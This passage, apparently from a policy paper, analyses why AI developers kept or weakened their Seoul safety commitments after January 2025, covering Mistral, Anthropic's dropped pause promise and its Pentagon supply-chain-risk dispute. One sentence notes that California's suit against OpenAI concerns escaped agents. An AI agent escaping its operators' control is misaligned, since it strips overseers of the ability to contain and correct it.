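After January 2025, signatories outside the United States did worse than American ones at both publishing frameworks and setting thresholds. If support from the home government made companies keep their pledges, we would expect the opposite.

The French company Mistral fits the threat-of-law explanation especially poorly, because it faced an approaching European law and published no framework. Similarly, in Meyer's container industry, a credible threat did not produce the expected self-regulation. One possible reply is that a pledge can only prevent a law that is still uncertain. The EU had adopted its AI Act before the Seoul deadline, so Mistral could no longer avoid the law by publishing a framework early. On this view, the law gave Mistral no reason to keep its voluntary promise.

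The reply is reasonable, but it makes the explanation hard to disprove, because a weak, strong or certain threat can now explain why a company did nothing.

Competition does not explain the foreign companies' behavior well either. Most of them, including Mistral and Samsung, were further from the frontier, so publishing a framework would have restricted them little because its stricter rules might never apply. The better explanation may be that few people were watching them. American developers face journalists, watchdog groups and staff who read their safety policies closely, and many of their peers already had such policies. Reputation and private authority are most useful for explaining this difference, since both depend on an audience that cares.

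### Cheap and costly promises

The promises that lasted were mostly the ones that were easier to keep. Companies kept their frameworks online, gave models to CAISI and published safety reports, some of them late. Keeping the promise to halt could put a company behind its competitors, and four leading developers qualified or weakened that promise.

Competition could explain this pattern, but so could a reduced threat of regulation. As the example shows, a company that stops expecting regulation also drops its most burdensome promises first. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a burdensome promise unrelated to competition, and the Seoul text has few of those.

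Protecting model weights comes closest, because good security is expensive but does not require a company to stop work. Companies already scored very low on public evidence of this protection under President Biden, who had asked for it, so Washington's later turn cannot explain those scores. The companies were neglecting an expensive promise that outsiders could barely observe, as Potoski and Prakash would expect in a club without audits.

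Reputation is a weaker explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause. That was the company's best-known safety promise, and dropping it lost the company some trust. Either Anthropic thought its reputation mattered less than its position in the race, or it hoped to earn some of the trust back with its new Risk Reports.

Washington seems to have directly caused one break in the record. In September 2026, the White House reportedly put a hold on giving new models to UK AISI, but it did so out of renewed federal concern rather than indifference to safety.

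### Why there is no reliable estimate

Researchers would normally measure the effect of Washington's turn by comparing American companies with others before and after January 2025, but this comparison is misleading for the publication of frameworks. Before the inauguration, four of the eleven American signatories had a framework, and by March 2025 nine did, a rise of 45 percentage points. Among the nine other signatories, the number went from one to three, a rise of 22 points. Subtracting the second rise from the first suggests that Washington's loss of interest *increased* publication by 23 points.

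That result is unreliable. The Paris deadline fell three weeks after the inauguration, and the American companies included most of the large developers able to meet it, so the foreign companies are a poor guide to what the American ones would have done under a different president. The numbers are also very small.

The sample is even smaller for the promise to halt, because only a handful of companies had made one definite enough to weaken. All of them were American and faced the same administration. Researchers therefore can't compare Anthropic or OpenAI with an American frontier developer that Washington left alone, or with a French or Korean developer at the frontier.

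Other things also changed at around the same time as Washington's policy. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a cheap model that rivalled some of the best American ones, on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump took office. A company that loosened its policy that spring could have been reacting to either event. Over the next year, models came closer to the thresholds, the EU published its Code of Practice and California passed SB 53. Companies also copied one another, so the policies of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are not three independent pieces of evidence.

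Better information about the same companies could help even without adding more companies. Drafts and internal emails might show when a company decided to loosen its policy and what its managers were worried about. California's suit against OpenAI could make some of that company's documents public, although the case concerns escaped agents, not the wording of its framework. If a future administration threatened strict regulation, comparing the companies' policies then with their policies now would also be useful, as long as their rivals and technology hadn't changed too much.

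### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Before its dispute with Anthropic over military use, Washington had mostly withdrawn its support for safety promises. In that dispute, it punished a company for keeping its own limits. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that the government thinks could endanger its systems. The label can shut a company out of defence work.

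Anthropic did not give way and went to court. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation, two to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

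The case shows that an American AI company can hold a position against direct pressure from its own government, at least for a while and with consequences for the company. It also makes Anthropic's behaviour harder to explain by politics alone, because the company gave up its duty to pause when Washington was merely unhelpful but kept its military limits when Washington was hostile.

The most likely reason is that keeping the two promises would have hurt Anthropic in different ways. Refusing some military uses risked contracts and official goodwill, but the company could keep training new models as fast as before. A pause would have slowed the research itself. The limits may also have earned Anthropic respect from staff and customers, which would offset part of the loss. This is the trade-off in the invented example, with an added penalty for keeping the promise.

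Other companies would not necessarily act as Anthropic did. Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, and a company with more government business or less interest in its reputation might have given in. Others may also have learned from the designation to avoid such a dispute, and if a company decided not to ask for a limit, outsiders would not know.

The appeals court's reasoning could also affect safety promises. Paragraph III of the Seoul text allows companies to limit risks by changing how a model behaves. To do that, a company must be able to influence the model, and the court accepted that ability as a risk. The ruling concerns military supply and doesn't forbid safeguards, but a defence official could now treat a developer's continuing control over its model as a reason not to buy it.

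Anthropic's two limits on military use were never part of the Seoul commitments, which do not list forbidden customers or uses. Anthropic could have dropped both limits without breaking any of the eight undertakings. A company could sell models for autonomous weapons and still meet all eight, if it assessed the risks and stayed within its thresholds. The commitments also do not address what a company should do if it wants to restrict how its home government uses its models.
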